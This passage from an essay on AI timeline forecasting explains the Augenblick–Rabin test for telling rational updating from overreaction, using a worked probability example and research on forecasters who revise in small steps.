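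The August forecasts gave slightly earlier dates than April's, but they also assumed that AI develops as fast as technically possible, with no government intervention to slow it. The group had not been clear about this assumption before. Someone comparing the two sets of dates could mistake the effect of the new condition for a change of opinion.

### A test for overreaction

A forecaster who keeps changing her mind may be following the evidence or overreacting to noise. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin devised a test that can distinguish the two without any knowledge of what she read. The test uses a series of her probabilities for the same event, such as "an AI company will have an automated coder by the end of 2028".

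The test compares two quantities. *Movement* is the sum of the squared changes in a forecaster's probability. *Uncertainty* is p(1 − p), where p is her current probability. It is largest at 50% and zero when she is sure. If her probabilities are rational, her movement should equal the fall in her uncertainty, on average over many questions.

The reason is that a rational forecaster can't predict the direction of her own next revision. If she expected to go up, she should go up now. Her present probability p is therefore the average of the values that her next probability, p′, might take. This gives

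average of (p′ − p)² = average of p′² − p²

The average fall in uncertainty is p(1 − p) minus the average of p′(1 − p′). Since the average of p′ is p, this simplifies to the average of p′² minus p², which is also the average squared change in the forecast. The average squared change therefore equals the average fall in uncertainty at each step, and the same holds for the totals over any series of steps.

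Suppose a forecaster starts at a probability of 0.3, goes up to 0.5 after an impressive launch, and returns to 0.3 when the excitement fades. The next launch has the same effect, so her path is 0.3, 0.5, 0.3, 0.5, 0.3. Each of the four changes is 0.2, which squares to 0.04, so her total movement is 0.16. Her uncertainty is 0.21 at both the start and the end, so she is no surer than when she began.

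A rational forecaster could move from 0.3 to 0.5 and back twice, though this looks like overreaction. Suppose that at 0.3 there is a 60% chance of news that takes her to 0.5 and a 40% chance of news that rules the event out. At 0.5 there is a 71% chance of news that takes her back to 0.3 and a 29% chance of news that makes the event certain. At each point, her current probability is the weighted average of her possible next ones. She has about an 18% chance of following the whole path (0.6 × 0.71 × 0.6 × 0.71). Otherwise, she becomes certain along the way that the event will or won't happen. Only excess movement across many separate questions would be evidence of overreaction.

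Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates can't be tested in this way yet, because they are medians and the test needs probabilities for a fixed deadline. The two also talk to each other and answer related questions, so their forecasts amount to little more than one independent series. Their reversal in 2026 therefore does not show that they overreacted, either in 2025 or in the spring.

The test also requires the question's meaning to stay the same. If the organisers change the benchmark and the forecaster raises her probability from 0.3 to 0.5, the increase reflects the new question as well as any new evidence.

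In *Small Steps to Accuracy* (2020), Pavel Atanasov and colleagues studied how people revised their forecasts in a four-year tournament on world politics. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small changes, while weaker ones tended to repeat their first answer or make rare, large changes. This doesn't prove that small changes cause accuracy, because someone whose first forecast is good has less to correct, and someone who follows the news closely receives it in smaller pieces.

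Updating in small steps also works poorly when the news is big. A forecaster who raised her FrontierMath estimate from 10% to 15% after o3 would have been 26 points too low, much further from the result than those who went to 50%. How far to update depends on how surprising the news is, as well as how reliable it is. For example, when a reader asked the AI Futures Project whether OpenAI's Astra had influenced its August forecast, the Project said no, because the forecast already assumed that a more powerful model would arrive every few months.
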